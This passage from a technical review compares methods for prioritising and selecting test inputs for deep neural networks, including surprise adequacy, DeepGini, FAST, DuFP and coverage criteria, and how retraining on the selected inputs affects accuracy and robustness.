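Weiss and Tonella found that DSA ranked inputs less well than DeepGini, but Zhang and colleagues found that DSA caught nearly twice as many failures. Most of the disagreement comes from tasks with two classes. In the 2026 results on unaltered digits, DeepGini found more failures on one network (68.8 to DSA's 45.3), and DSA found more on the other two. On unaltered reviews, DSA found between 116 and 124 of a possible 125 failures on all four networks. On a test set with apps from 2019, every app DSA selected was a failure at every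 budget, even though the network classified 96 per cent of that set correctly.

#### The top of the list and the whole list

The two studies' results may differ partly because they measured different things. The network in the larger-budget experiment got about 3,100 of 25,000 reviews wrong. If a ranking put 610 of these failures among the first 750 reviews and scattered the rest at random, its APFD would be only about 58 per cent, because four-fifths of the failures would still be spread across the list. Weiss and Tonella reported a higher APFD for DSA on IMDb, 66.2 per cent, so DSA could be excellent at the top of the list and still have a mediocre score overall.

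DeepGini could show the reverse pattern. In a two-class task, the most uncertain inputs are those where the network gives each class a probability close to 0.5. If those probabilities are accurate, the network gets about half of these inputs right. DeepGini should then find about 62 failures in its top 125 inputs, and it found between 60 and 69 on the four unaltered review settings. It can't do much better at the top of a two-class list, but it may keep finding failures much further down.

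If this is the whole explanation, a team with a very small labeling budget should prefer DSA, and a team that can label a large share of its inputs should prefer DeepGini. Neither study tests this directly, because Weiss and Tonella report no counts for small budgets and Zhang and colleagues report no APFD.

#### Which class DSA uses

DSA's success on two-class tasks is surprising. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to DSA finding inputs close to the boundary between classes, but a network should get about half of such inputs wrong, not 95 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, DSA would have to find errors that the network makes with confidence, which output uncertainty misses.

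If 610 of 750 selected answers are wrong and there are only two classes, reversing all 750 would correct 610 answers and spoil 140. This network's accuracy would rise from 87.6 to about 89.5 per cent. A gain of that size would be remarkable for a method that uses no new labels, but it may be possible.

A less welcome possibility is that the calculation used the correct labels. DSA compares an input with training data from its own class, which for a failing input could mean either the class the network predicted or the true one, and the choice greatly affects the score. In the four-neuron example, the network put the new input B in A's class, and B's surprise was about 0.25. If B really belonged to C's class and a program used that label instead, it would measure the distance from B to C, and the surprise would rise to about 1. B's activations would be the same, so the score would be higher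 only because the network was wrong, which is what the score was supposed to predict.

The definition of DSA rules this out. Kim and colleagues used the predicted class when they proposed the score and again in their 2023 evaluation. Weiss and colleagues did the same in their 2021 review and tested their code against the original implementation. Weiss and Tonella built on that code, so their results should be free of the problem.

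It is unclear whether DSA used the correct labels in the 2026 study. Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparing distances to "same-class versus different-class neighbors", which could refer to the correct class or the predicted class, and refer readers to their code repository for implementation details. Their digit results are some evidence that it didn't use the correct labels. On one network, about 510 of 10,000 images were failing inputs, and DSA found only 45 out of 125, when a score that contained the correct labels should have done better. Until someone establishes which class the code uses, the near-perfect counts on reviews and apps are a weak basis for preferring DSA to output uncertainty.

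#### Layers and likelihoods

Differences in how the studies set up surprise adequacy could also matter. A tester has to choose which layer supplies the activation traces. Weiss and colleagues cite a case from the original work where this choice changed the score's ability to detect unusual inputs from 0.99 to 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When Kim and colleagues used surprise to detect adversarial images, the deepest inner layer worked best in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, attack and type of surprise.

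The results for LSA suggest that such choices did affect the comparison. In Weiss and Tonella's study, LSA was only a few points behind DSA on MNIST, at 87.5 per cent. In the 2026 study, on three networks for the same unaltered digits, LSA found an average of 4.2 failing images, compared with 4.1 for random choice. A score that ranks failures well overall would normally beat chance at the top of the list too, although results there can differ from those for the whole list. Weiss and Tonella fitted a separate density estimate for each predicted class, as the score's inventors recommend, and a study that used a single estimate for all classes could get worse results.

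Zhang and colleagues advise testers of classifiers to "always prioritize inputs with high model surprise", but their results support this only for DSA. LSA, which also uses activation traces, found about as many failing inputs as random choice across their classification settings.

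## Inputs on which output uncertainty misleads

Output uncertainty usually ranks failing inputs better than coverage does, but it misranks two kinds of input. The first is a confident error, a failing input that the network classifies with high confidence, meaning a high top probability. Uncertainty scores put the least confident predictions first, so they rank confident errors last. The second is an input that the network classifies correctly but with low confidence. These inputs rank near the top and use up the labelling budget without revealing a failure.

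Ordinary test data includes both images that a network classifies correctly with low confidence and images that it misclassifies with higher confidence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023) ranked the test images of ten classifiers by confidence and counted the failures among the lowest 10 per cent. On one CIFAR-10 network, 46 per cent of the images in that group were correctly classified. On a network that reads house numbers, 27 per cent of the misclassified images were outside that group.

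### Calibration and ranking

It is tempting to blame these cases on poor calibration. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it gets 80 per cent right of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. For every level of confidence $q$,

$$P\big(\hat{y} = y \;\big|\; \max_c p_c = q\big) = q$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $y$ the correct one. An overconfident network gets fewer answers right than its probabilities suggest.

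An uncertainty ranking depends only on the order of the scores, not on whether the probabilities are accurate. If a well-calibrated network gives 9,000 images a confidence of 0.99 and another 1,000 a confidence of 0.70, it fails on 90 of the first group and 300 of the second. Ranking by uncertainty puts the 1,000 images first, and the APFD is about 0.83. If the network gave the same answers with confidences of 0.9999 and 0.95, it would be badly overconfident, but the APFD would stay the same because the order of the images wouldn't change.

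The 90 confident errors lower the APFD, which would have been 0.95 if they had been among the 1,000 uncertain images. Even a well-calibrated network makes such errors, because it is wrong on about one in a hundred of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.99. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A network that gives every input a confidence of 0.9 and gets 90 per cent right is perfectly calibrated, but a tester can't use its confidence to decide which inputs to check first.

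Some recalibration methods change the ranking of inputs and others don't. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the numbers that go into softmax by a constant. This can change the ranking only when there are more than two classes. For the earlier inputs with probabilities (0.50, 0.50, 0) and (0.55, 0.225, 0.225), dividing by 2 leaves the first input's top probability at 0.50 but lowers the second's from 0.55 to 0.44, so the second becomes the more uncertain. Such swaps don't necessarily move failing inputs forward.

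### Test data built to mislead

Hu and colleagues generated many inputs of both kinds to find out how much damage they could do. They tested two networks on each of five image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, house numbers, traffic signs, and CIFAR-100. A genetic algorithm changed the contrast and brightness of test images or added blur and noise, then kept the most promising versions and altered them again, within a limit on how much any pixel could change.

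For most datasets, an image counted as uncertain but correct if the network classified it correctly with a confidence of at most 0.5 and its confidence in the top two classes differed by no more than 0.01. An image counted as a confident error if the network misclassified it with a confidence above 0.95. The thresholds were looser for CIFAR-100, where a confidence of 0.5 was enough for a confident error. The researchers then added images of one kind or the other to the ordinary test images, matching the number in the labelling budget. With 10,000 test images and a budget of 10 per cent, they added 1,000.

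Their measure, test relative coverage, has nothing to do with neurons. It is the number of failing inputs a method finds, divided by the most it could have found:

$$\mathrm{TRC} = \frac{\text{failures found}}{\min(\text{all failures},\ \text{budget})}$$

The table gives averages over the ten networks at a budget of 10 per cent. It includes two methods not yet described. PRIMA alters both the input and the network many times and trains a model to predict failures from how the answers change. ATS (adaptive test selection) selects inputs that differ from one another in their three highest output probabilities.

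| Method | Ordinary images | Uncertain but correct images added | Confident errors added | Share of the added errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus top probability | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| DSA | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
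| Random choice | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

#### Uncertain but correct images

The simplest score lost the most, falling from 0.70 to 0.09, which is below random choice. The journal version, *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), also reports this loss of 86.85 per cent as the largest. The average loss was 58 per cent, or 52 per cent with random choice included, which hardly changed.

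These are deliberately constructed worst cases. The added images have almost the lowest confidence possible, and there are exactly enough of them to fill the budget, so ranking by confidence uses nearly all of it on them. A tester is unlikely to encounter such a collection by chance. Weiss and Tonella's objection to adversarial test sets also applies here, except that the bias is against uncertainty instead of in its favour.

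Among the alternatives to DeepGini, DSA, which uses inner activations, fell almost as far, while PRIMA and ATS held up better. Hu and colleagues suggest that PRIMA held up because small alterations often don't change the network's answer to such an image, even though the image lies close to the boundary between two classes.

#### Confident errors

DeepGini and the top-probability score found almost none of the added confident errors. Their TRC fell by about a third, but this overstates the harm to the rest of the ranking. On one digit network, DeepGini found 92 per cent of 193 failing images, or about 178. After the researchers added 1,000 confident errors, it still found about 180 failures, but its TRC was 0.18 because the divisor had grown from 193 to 1,000. On a house-number network that already had more failures than the budget could cover, DeepGini's TRC was 0.57 both before and after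 the errors were added.

Confident errors therefore stay at the bottom of the list and displace nothing at the top, whereas uncertain but correct inputs push real failures out of the labelling budget. Missing the confident errors is acceptable if a team only wants to find some failures quickly, but not if it wants to know whether its network makes dangerous mistakes, because it will stop labelling long before it reaches the confident errors.

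Hu and colleagues report an average loss of 39.8 per cent for this test, but that figure is unreliable. For two methods not in the table above, the starting values in the comparison are far higher than the values given elsewhere in the same paper (0.93 against 0.47 for one of them).

DSA's sharp drop in performance is also hard to explain. On one house-number network, it found 470 failures with its first 1,000 labels before the new images were added and about 210 afterwards, including roughly 90 of the new errors. An input's DSA depends on the training data and not on the other test inputs, so the remaining 910 labels should have gone to the same images as before and found at least 380 of the original failures, not about 120. Hu and colleagues suggest that the new images changed the map of distances between test and training data, but the definition of DSA doesn't allow for that. An error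 in the experiment seems more likely, so the result is weak evidence that DSA is useless against confident errors.

### Why adversarial test sets can flatter uncertainty

Some of the early evidence for uncertainty scores came from test sets that favoured them. In *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019) proposed choosing test inputs by the network's uncertainty, when most research on the problem focused on coverage and surprise. They trained one classifier on CIFAR-10 and one on Fashion-MNIST, both more than 92 per cent accurate, and measured how strongly each score correlated with whether the classifier's answer was right.

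The uncertainty scores had correlations of about 0.4 on real images and 0.6 after the researchers added adversarial ones. In a revised version from November 2019, which covers five networks and five attacks, these correlations were about 0.3 and 0.6. The surprise scores had correlations close to zero on real images, a much worse result than Weiss and Tonella later obtained with DSA.

Part of the rise from 0.4 to 0.6 is arithmetic. When one of two variables is a plain yes or no, their correlation depends on how common each answer is. Let $p$ be the share of failing inputs and $d$ the gap between the average scores of failing and correct inputs, in standard deviations within each group. Then

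$$r = \frac{d}{\sqrt{d^2 + \dfrac{1}{p(1-p)}}}$$

The Pearson correlation for the top probability on CIFAR-10 was 0.44 when about 8 per cent of the images failed. Adding 5,000 adversarial images to 10,000 real ones raises the share of failures to about 38 per cent. If the gap $d$ stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 0.67, even though the score would separate right from wrong answers no better than before. The measured correlations were 0.86 to 0.87, so the score must also have separated the adversarial images from correct answers more clearly than it separated ordinary failures.

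One reason, given by Weiss and Tonella, is that many attacks stop as soon as the answer changes. Ma and colleagues suggest another, that attacks add a kind of noise that is absent from the training data and lowers the network's confidence whether or not the answer changes. To separate the effect of noise from that of error, they attacked 100 images from each dataset step by step and kept the last version of each image that the network classified correctly and the first that it got wrong.

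For these pairs, the top probability's Pearson correlation with errors was only 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST. Two scores based on Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off neurons at random, did much better on CIFAR-10, reaching 0.76 and 0.79. Ma and colleagues' conclusion that no score does well on adversarial images alone therefore holds for Fashion-MNIST but not for CIFAR-10.

Other attacks can produce failures that uncertainty scores miss. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, mixed ordinary images with images from five attacks. On three of their four image datasets, DeepGini's APFD was between 49.6 and 51.6 per cent, about the same as random order. Some of these attacks, including PGD, can keep altering an image after the network has changed its answer, which makes the network confident in its wrong answer. DeepGini ranks such images last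 and those from gentler attacks first, so the two effects probably cancelled out. Results on adversarial data therefore depend as much on when the attack stops as on the uncertainty score.

### Removing features before measuring uncertainty

In *FAST*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce a network's confidence in its errors. They found that some features in the inner layers contribute little to confident correct predictions but can contribute a lot to confident wrong ones. A feature is a single neuron or, in a layer that scans images for patterns, one of its pattern detectors. FAST switches those features off and recalculates the uncertainty.

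To find them, FAST takes training images that the network classifies correctly with high confidence, using a threshold of 0.9. For each class $c$ and feature $i$ in a chosen layer, it measures how much the average probability of the class drops when feature $i$ is set to zero:

$$\text{contribution}_i(c) = \frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x \in D_c} \big[\,p_c(x) - p_c^{(-i)}(x)\,\big]$$

where $D_c$ is the set of training images for that class and $p_c^{(-i)}$ is the probability without the feature. For a new input, FAST looks up the predicted class, sets the features with the lowest contributions to that class to zero (typically 5 per cent of them), and runs the remaining layers again. DeepGini or another uncertainty score then uses the new probabilities.

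Suppose a network gives both a real cat and a misclassified dog a probability of 0.97 for "cat". If the dog's score depended on features the network doesn't need to recognize real cats, its probability might fall to 0.70 while the cat's stays at 0.96. The dog would then rank as more uncertain than the cat, instead of tying with it.

On eight image classifiers, FAST had an average APFD of 85.4 per cent on ordinary test data, compared with 83.0 for DeepGini. On corrupted images, which are a form of distribution shift, the averages were 73.6 and 71.2, and FAST did better on all eight networks. The gain was less than one point on film reviews and spoken commands. These figures cover all failing inputs together and don't separate out the gain from confident errors.

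Which features are removed matters more than removing some. Chen and colleagues also tried removing the features that had the lowest average activations, activated least often, or varied least. All three methods did worse than choosing by contribution, and some did worse than removing features at random. So the size of an activation is a poor guide to its effect on the answer. This is also a problem for neuron coverage, which counts activations by size.

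FAST's performance also depends on the layer it is applied to and how many features it removes. It worked best in a deep layer and sometimes did worse than plain uncertainty in shallower ones. Removing too many features hurt its performance because it made the network less confident about inputs it had classified correctly.

The gain did not carry over when Li and colleagues ran FAST on six other classifiers. On ordinary data, its APFD was below DeepGini's for all six. On corrupted data it was higher for three, by less than a point, and on adversarial data for one. The largest gap was on ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, where FAST scored 80.6 per cent on ordinary images and DeepGini 86.9. A poor match between the recommended settings and the new networks is a more plausible explanation than a misunderstanding of the method, because Jialuo Chen, first author on the FAST paper,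 also co-authored the later study. A tester should compare FAST with DeepGini on some labelled data before relying on it.

### Combining ambiguity with atypicality

Li and colleagues base their method, DuFP, on the idea that a prediction can be doubtful in two ways. It is ambiguous if another class fits the input nearly as well, and atypical if the input is unlike the training examples of the predicted class. A prediction can be unambiguous but wrong when the input is far from all the training data.

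DuFP measures both in the last inner layer, not from the output probabilities. It groups the training images' activation traces by their correct class and scales each trace to length 1. For a new input with trace $z$, it finds the distance $r_c(z)$ to a near neighbour in each class $c$. (Which neighbour it uses depends on the size of the class, so that large classes don't seem closer merely because they have more examples.) In a layer with $d$ neurons, and with classes of equal size, the two scores are

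$$\text{ambiguity} = \left(\frac{r_{\hat{c}}(z)}{r_{c^*}(z)}\right)^{d}, \qquad \text{atypicality} \propto r_{\hat{c}}(z)^{d}$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted class and $c^*$ its closest rival. If the classes differ in size, the ambiguity score also takes into account how common each one is.

With two neurons, an input at a distance of 0.2 from its predicted class and 0.4 from the rival has an ambiguity of 0.25. Another input, at distances of 0.8 and 1.6, has the same ambiguity but 16 times the atypicality. DuFP takes the logarithm of both scores, rescales each to between 0 and 1 over the test set, and adds them with weights that are normally 0.8 for ambiguity and 0.2 for atypicality.

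Li and colleagues tested it on four image datasets and two text datasets, AG News (news stories) and DBPedia (encyclopedia entries). Each cell gives the APFD in per cent for DeepGini, FAST and DuFP, in that order.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Corrupted | Half adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.7 / 82.0 / 87.5 | 54.8 / 55.0 / 55.9 | 51.6 / 51.5 / 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 / 76.8 / 78.8 | 70.1 / 70.6 / 72.5 | 49.6 / 49.3 / 55.6 |
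| House numbers | 88.7 / 86.6 / 90.9 | 87.8 / 85.6 / 90.0 | 50.3 / 49.1 / 65.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 86.9 / 80.6 / 87.4 | 86.0 / 79.0 / 86.6 | 84.3 / 77.3 / 85.1 |
| AG News | 85.1 / 84.8 / 86.3 | 73.2 / 73.6 / 74.8 | 75.8 / 76.0 / 76.5 |
| DBPedia | 90.7 / 90.4 / 95.6 | 80.7 / 80.7 / 81.8 | 82.7 / 82.3 / 84.7 |

DuFP did better than DeepGini in all 18 cases, with an average gain of 2.4 points on ordinary data, 1.5 on corrupted data and 6.7 on adversarial data. Most of the adversarial gain comes from Fashion-MNIST and the house-number dataset. Those two gains are larger than they look, because about half the inputs fail and even a perfect ranking would then score only about 75.

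How much of this a tester can expect depends on the weights given to ambiguity and atypicality. Rankings were usually best when the two scores were combined, and ambiguity contributed more than atypicality. On ImageNet-100, the researchers cut the weight of atypicality from 0.2 to 0.01 after validation on labelled training images, leaving it almost no role. With many classes and few examples of each, distances in a large layer are a less reliable measure of what is typical. DuFP also does not apply to regression, and it took 19 minutes to rank the DBPedia texts, while DeepGini took a fraction of a second.

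#### Whether inner activations add information

The last layer of a classifier reduces hundreds of activations to one number per class, so inputs with different traces can end up with the same probabilities. Inner activations can therefore contain information that the output lacks, and DuFP's results are good evidence that some of it helps identify errors. But DuFP also uses the correct labels of the training data, which DeepGini doesn't need, and the experiment doesn't separate how much the activations and the stored examples each contribute to DuFP's lead.

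DuFP also resembles older scores. Its ambiguity score is a ratio of distances, much like DSA, and its atypicality score measures how sparse the training data are around an input, much like LSA. Li and colleagues tested surprise only after converting it into surprise coverage, which ranks inputs badly, and did not sort inputs directly by DSA. Most of the surprise coverage versions scored close to 50. In the FAST experiments, DSA averaged 81.8 per cent on ordinary data, only about a point behind DeepGini. A direct comparison on the same networks would show how much DuFP improves on existing activation-based scores.

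Ranking inputs by total neuron coverage, the number of neurons they activate, gave inconsistent results. It had the highest APFD of any method on the adversarial house numbers, at 69.4 per cent, but only 28.1 per cent on ordinary DBPedia texts. The failing DBPedia texts tended to activate fewer neurons, as did the failing film reviews in Weiss and Tonella's study.

The evidence on distribution shift is narrow for both repairs. FAST's original experiments covered corrupted inputs, and Li and colleagues added adversarial ones, but neither study tested natural shifts, such as reviews from another website. This gap is common in the field. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 26 papers on test selection. Eleven used adversarial data and eight used corrupted data, but only two used natural shifts and none changed how common each class was.

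## Retraining experiments

Retraining experiments measure how much a network improves when a team trains it again on the selected inputs, after people have labelled them. Most selection methods improve the network about as much as random selection does. In one large study, the method that found the most failing inputs selected the worst training data.

### How the experiments work

The researchers start with a trained network and a pool of inputs outside its training data. They select a fixed number by some score, look up the labels and train the network again. If $M$ is the old network, $M'$ the new one and $E$ a set of inputs that the method did not select, then

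$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{acc}(M', E) - \mathrm{acc}(M, E)$$

where acc is the share of inputs that a network gets right. The selected inputs have to stay out of $E$, because a network can memorise its training data without getting better at anything else.

Almost any new data can raise accuracy, so retraining experiments also need to compare a method's gain with that of random selection. If a method raises accuracy from 90 to 93 per cent and the same number of random inputs raises it to 92.8, the new labels were worthwhile, but selecting inputs with the method added only 0.2 points.

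Researchers can retrain the network on the old and new data together or on the new data alone. Adding 200 images to 60,000 old ones enlarges the training set by a third of a per cent, so it may hardly matter which 200 are chosen. Training on the 200 alone gives them far more influence, but the network may lose some of what it had learned.

Chance matters more in a retraining experiment than in a ranking experiment. When programmers fix a bug, the rest of the program usually stays the same. Dong and colleagues point out that a retrained network can differ so much from the original that it is in effect a new network, and that it is not necessarily more robust. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two single training runs may therefore be due to chance.

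### Ordinary and corrupted data

Weiss and Tonella guarded against this by running their retraining experiment on 100 networks per dataset. They split each test set into one part for selecting inputs and another for measuring accuracy, then added the selected inputs to the original training data.

On ordinary data, retraining barely improved accuracy. With random selection, average accuracy stayed at 99.15 per cent for the MNIST networks and rose from 83.72 to 83.95 per cent for the IMDb networks. All other methods came within 0.3 points of random selection, except neuron coverage (NC) on IMDb, which did 0.39 points worse.

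The test sets that mixed ordinary and corrupted inputs left more room for improvement. The first two rows of the table give accuracy in per cent, and the other rows give the difference from random selection in percentage points. Both "additional" and "total" rank inputs by coverage, but only "additional" gives credit for covering something new.

| Selection method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | IMDb |
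|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.68 | 72.17 | 64.74 | 80.28 |
| Random | 95.52 | 75.20 | 65.66 | 81.45 |
| DSA | +0.80 | +1.41 | +0.38 | +0.48 |
| DeepGini | +0.89 | +1.30 | +0.57 | +0.37 |
| 1 minus top probability | +0.90 | +1.44 | +0.42 | +0.38 |
| NBC, additional | +0.26 | +0.71 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| NBC, total | −1.05 | −0.93 | −0.15 | +0.28 |
| NC, additional | +0.03 | +0.33 | +0.12 | −0.64 |
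| KMNC, two sections, total | −1.87 | −1.96 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

On Fashion-MNIST, random selection raised accuracy by 3.03 points and DSA raised it by 4.44, almost half as much again. KMNC's gain was about a third of random selection's. On MNIST, the networks retrained on KMNC's selection reached 93.65 per cent, no better than before retraining. Weiss and Tonella remark that without the random baseline every method would have looked successful, which is true of nearly all the methods in the table other than KMNC.

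KMNC probably did badly because it tends to rank corrupted images last, so retraining used mostly ordinary images, from which the networks had little left to learn.

Methods that ranked failing inputs well did not always select good training data. On the mixed MNIST set, strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC), ranked by total coverage, placed failing images about as early in the ranking as DSA did. But retraining on the images it selected beat random selection by only 0.14 points, compared with 0.80 for DSA. Top-1 coverage was much worse at ranking failures, yet it gained 0.32 points.

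The differences between most methods were small compared with the variation between training runs. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DSA and the simple uncertainty scores. Their results support using either on corrupted images, but a team whose new data resembles its training set could pick inputs at random.

### Small selections

Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on only 50 to 200 selected inputs, in the same 30 settings they had used for finding failures, and the methods ranked in nearly the reverse order. The table gives averages for the classification tasks, where a method could find at most 125 failing inputs.

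| Selection method | Failing inputs found | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| KMNC | 13.5 | +4.37 |
| NC | 8.6 | +4.31 |
| Random | 15.6 | +4.27 |
| Entropy | 58.6 | +3.69 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | +3.59 |
| DSA | 105.1 | −0.28 |

The accuracy figures for NC and random selection are calculated from the paper's other results, and the figure for random selection uses 20 of the 22 classification settings. Two methods designed for choosing retraining data also failed to beat random selection. MCP, which picks inputs near the boundaries between classes, averaged 2.85 points. DAT, which combines uncertain inputs from familiar data with random ones from shifted data, averaged 4.01.

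#### Whether KMNC's lead matters

Zhang and colleagues report that KMNC is the best method for classification, but its lead over random selection is too small to be useful. In the same 20 settings, KMNC averaged 4.38 points and random selection 4.27, with KMNC ahead in ten and behind in ten. The whole lead comes from the Android apps, since random selection averaged 5.33 points on digits and reviews and KMNC averaged 5.31.

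KMNC did much worse when the researchers selected 500 to 1,000 reviews for one IMDb network. Random selection raised accuracy by 4.50 points, DeepGini raised it by 3.42, and KMNC lowered it by 0.18. KMNC was also the slowest method, taking about an hour per dataset on average.

Adversarial data account for much of the average accuracy gains. Three of the 22 classification settings include adversarial inputs, and they account for about 55 per cent of KMNC's total gain. The adversarial digits alone account for 39 per cent. The network initially got only half of that test set right, which left room for random selection to raise its accuracy by 38.34 points and KMNC by 37.42. Without the three adversarial settings, KMNC's average gain falls to 2.3 points.

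The steering results depend even more on one attack. PACE, which groups inputs into clusters and picks representatives of each, did best with an average gain of 5.25 points, but 97 per cent of that gain came from the one adversarial setting. NC had found by far the most steering failures, yet in at least six of the eight steering settings, retraining on the inputs it selected improved the network no more than retraining on random ones.

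#### A handicap for methods that find failures

Some of DeepGini's and DSA's apparent weakness comes from how the study measured accuracy. Zhang and colleagues evaluated each retrained network on all the inputs the selection method had not selected. A method that selects many failing inputs removes them from the evaluation set, which leaves fewer mistakes there for retraining to correct.

One digit network got about 514 of 10,000 images wrong. Averaged over the four budgets, random selection removed about seven of those failing images and DeepGini about 69. The largest possible gain on the remaining images was therefore 5.1 points for random selection and 4.5 for DeepGini. Their actual gains were 3.94 and 3.41 points, or 77 and 76 per cent of those limits, so the two methods were practically tied relative to what each could gain.

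The same calculation removes nearly all of random selection's lead over DSA on that network. It also removes nearly all of the lead over both methods on a second digit network, and most of it on the third. It makes little difference for the reviews, where thousands of failures remain whichever inputs a method selects. Weiss and Tonella avoided the problem by measuring accuracy on a separate part of the test set that no method selected from.

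#### The losses with DSA

No such handicap can explain DSA's worst results. On the test sets that included apps from 2018 and 2019, retraining on its selections lowered accuracy by 23.3 and 27.9 points. Without those two settings, DSA's average would rise from −0.28 to 2.25, still well below random selection. DSA did worse than random selection in all 20 settings where the two can be compared.

DSA's retraining results in this study are informative whether or not DSA used the correct labels, because they show what happened when the researchers trained networks on selections made up almost entirely of failing inputs.

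#### How much comes from training again

Many of the gains are too large for a few hundred new inputs to produce. Adding at most 200 random digits to the old training data raised one network's accuracy by 3.94 points. On ordinary reviews, random selection changed accuracy by −1.02 to +4.85 points, depending on the network. Most of the change probably comes from the extra round of training. Retraining each network without new inputs would show how much that round contributes.

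Zhang and colleagues ran the methods that involve chance, including KMNC, NC and random selection, three times and the others once. That is too few runs for a difference of a tenth of a point to be meaningful.

#### New data alone or with the old

The researchers compared retraining on old and new data together with retraining on new data alone, for both steering and apps. For steering, the combined data gave an average gain of 3.72 points, 2.06 more than new data alone. (The paper's summary gives 3.06, which doesn't match its results.) But this advantage comes entirely from the adversarial setting. In the other seven settings, new data alone did better, with an average gain of 0.78 points against 0.27.

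For apps, retraining on new data alone did better than retraining on old and new data together in 25 of 28 comparisons, by 0.95 points on average, and the main results for apps match that procedure. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because each app is a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features, about 99 per cent of them zero, so a small change in the pattern can flip the answer. They did not test that explanation. For digits and reviews, they followed an earlier study's advice and used old and new data together.

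#### Why the two studies disagree

Weiss and Tonella found DSA among the best methods and KMNC the worst, whereas the 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues found KMNC the best and DSA the worst. The two studies used KMNC very differently. Weiss and Tonella used two sections per neuron and ranked inputs by total coverage, while Zhang and colleagues built each selection step by step to cover as much as possible, which favours varied inputs.

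For DSA, the mix of failing and passing inputs selected is a likely reason. Weiss and Tonella selected a much larger share of the available inputs, and their version of DSA was less effective at ranking failing inputs above the rest, so its selections must have included many inputs that the network already got right. Neither study varied the share of failing inputs while keeping everything else the same.

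### Training on generated images

A team can also generate its training inputs, using coverage to steer the program. The main competitor is adversarial training, which uses an attack such as PGD to find the most damaging small change to each training image. In its standard form, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(F_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

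Here $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, $F_\theta$ is the network, and the loss $L$ grows as the output moves away from the label. The attack searches for the change $\delta_i$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that raises the loss most, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower that loss. The attack uses the gradient, not coverage, to calculate which pixel changes increase the loss fastest.

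#### Coverage against gradients

Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained networks on images generated by coverage-guided programs and by the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, then compared the networks' accuracy under attack. They used eight networks and three datasets. (They are a different group from the Yan and colleagues who varied the share of failures in test suites.)

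Yan and colleagues found that networks did not become steadily more robust as the coverage of their training sets increased. They would have if coverage worked as it does in ordinary software testing. The coverage-guided programs usually changed the images more, and more visibly, than the gradient-based attacks did. Yan and colleagues compare such images to program inputs that violate the program's stated requirements, where a failure may not count as a bug.

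Each kind of training mainly protected the network against the kind of image used in that training. Retraining on coverage-guided images did not protect networks against PGD, and adversarial training with PGD did not protect them against the coverage-guided changes. PGD training is therefore the better choice against gradient-based attacks, but networks trained this way still need testing with blur, rotation and other changes that a coverage-guided program may apply.

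*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison, adding a larger network, higher-resolution images and more ways of generating tests. It confirmed that coverage-driven methods are less effective than gradient-based ones at both uncovering failures and making networks more robust.

Yan and colleagues proposed that PGD training fails to repair the failures that coverage-guided programs find because these programs can make changes that gradient-based attacks cannot. Gradient-based attacks can make only differentiable changes, whose effect on the loss they can calculate with derivatives. To test this explanation, the replication also limited the coverage-guided programs to differentiable changes. PGD training still failed to repair the failures they found, so the type of change is not the whole reason.

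#### Person detection with and without coverage

These comparisons change the whole method of generating images, so they can't isolate the effect of coverage. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, came closer to doing so by using the same generator and switching only the coverage condition on or off. They used YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, to find people in photographs of crowds.

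They trained it on about 10,000 photographs and searched for failures among altered versions of 5,000 others. Some alterations were natural, such as changes in brightness, sharpness or scale. Others came from Daedalus, an attack that makes the detector report large numbers of false boxes. An altered image $x'$ counted as a failure if

$$\frac{\mathrm{mAP}(x')}{\mathrm{mAP}(x)} \le \alpha$$

where $x$ is the original image and $\alpha$ was 0.6 or 0.3. Mean average precision (mAP) is a standard score for detectors that is high when they find most of the objects and draw few false boxes. With the coverage condition switched on, $x'$ also had to have higher coverage than $x$, measured by NC, NBC, SNAC or the last two together.

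The team retrained the detector on the original training data plus the failures, producing 16 versions with a coverage condition and four without. The table gives the average improvement in mAP as a percentage of its starting value.

| Training images added | Coverage condition | Clean images | Adversarial images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alterations | yes | 26.29 | 60.25 | 36.71 |
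| Natural alterations | no | 25.93 | 63.46 | 39.34 |
| Daedalus attack | yes | 26.35 | 63.50 | 35.93 |
| Daedalus attack | no | 27.16 | 67.19 | 36.38 |

The detector improved more without the coverage condition in five of the six comparisons. This doesn't mean coverage did harm, because individual results varied more than these averages do. The two detectors trained on natural alterations without a coverage condition differed only in $\alpha$, but improved by 58.34 and 68.58 per cent on adversarial images. Pavlitskaya and colleagues conclude only that they found no evidence of a benefit.

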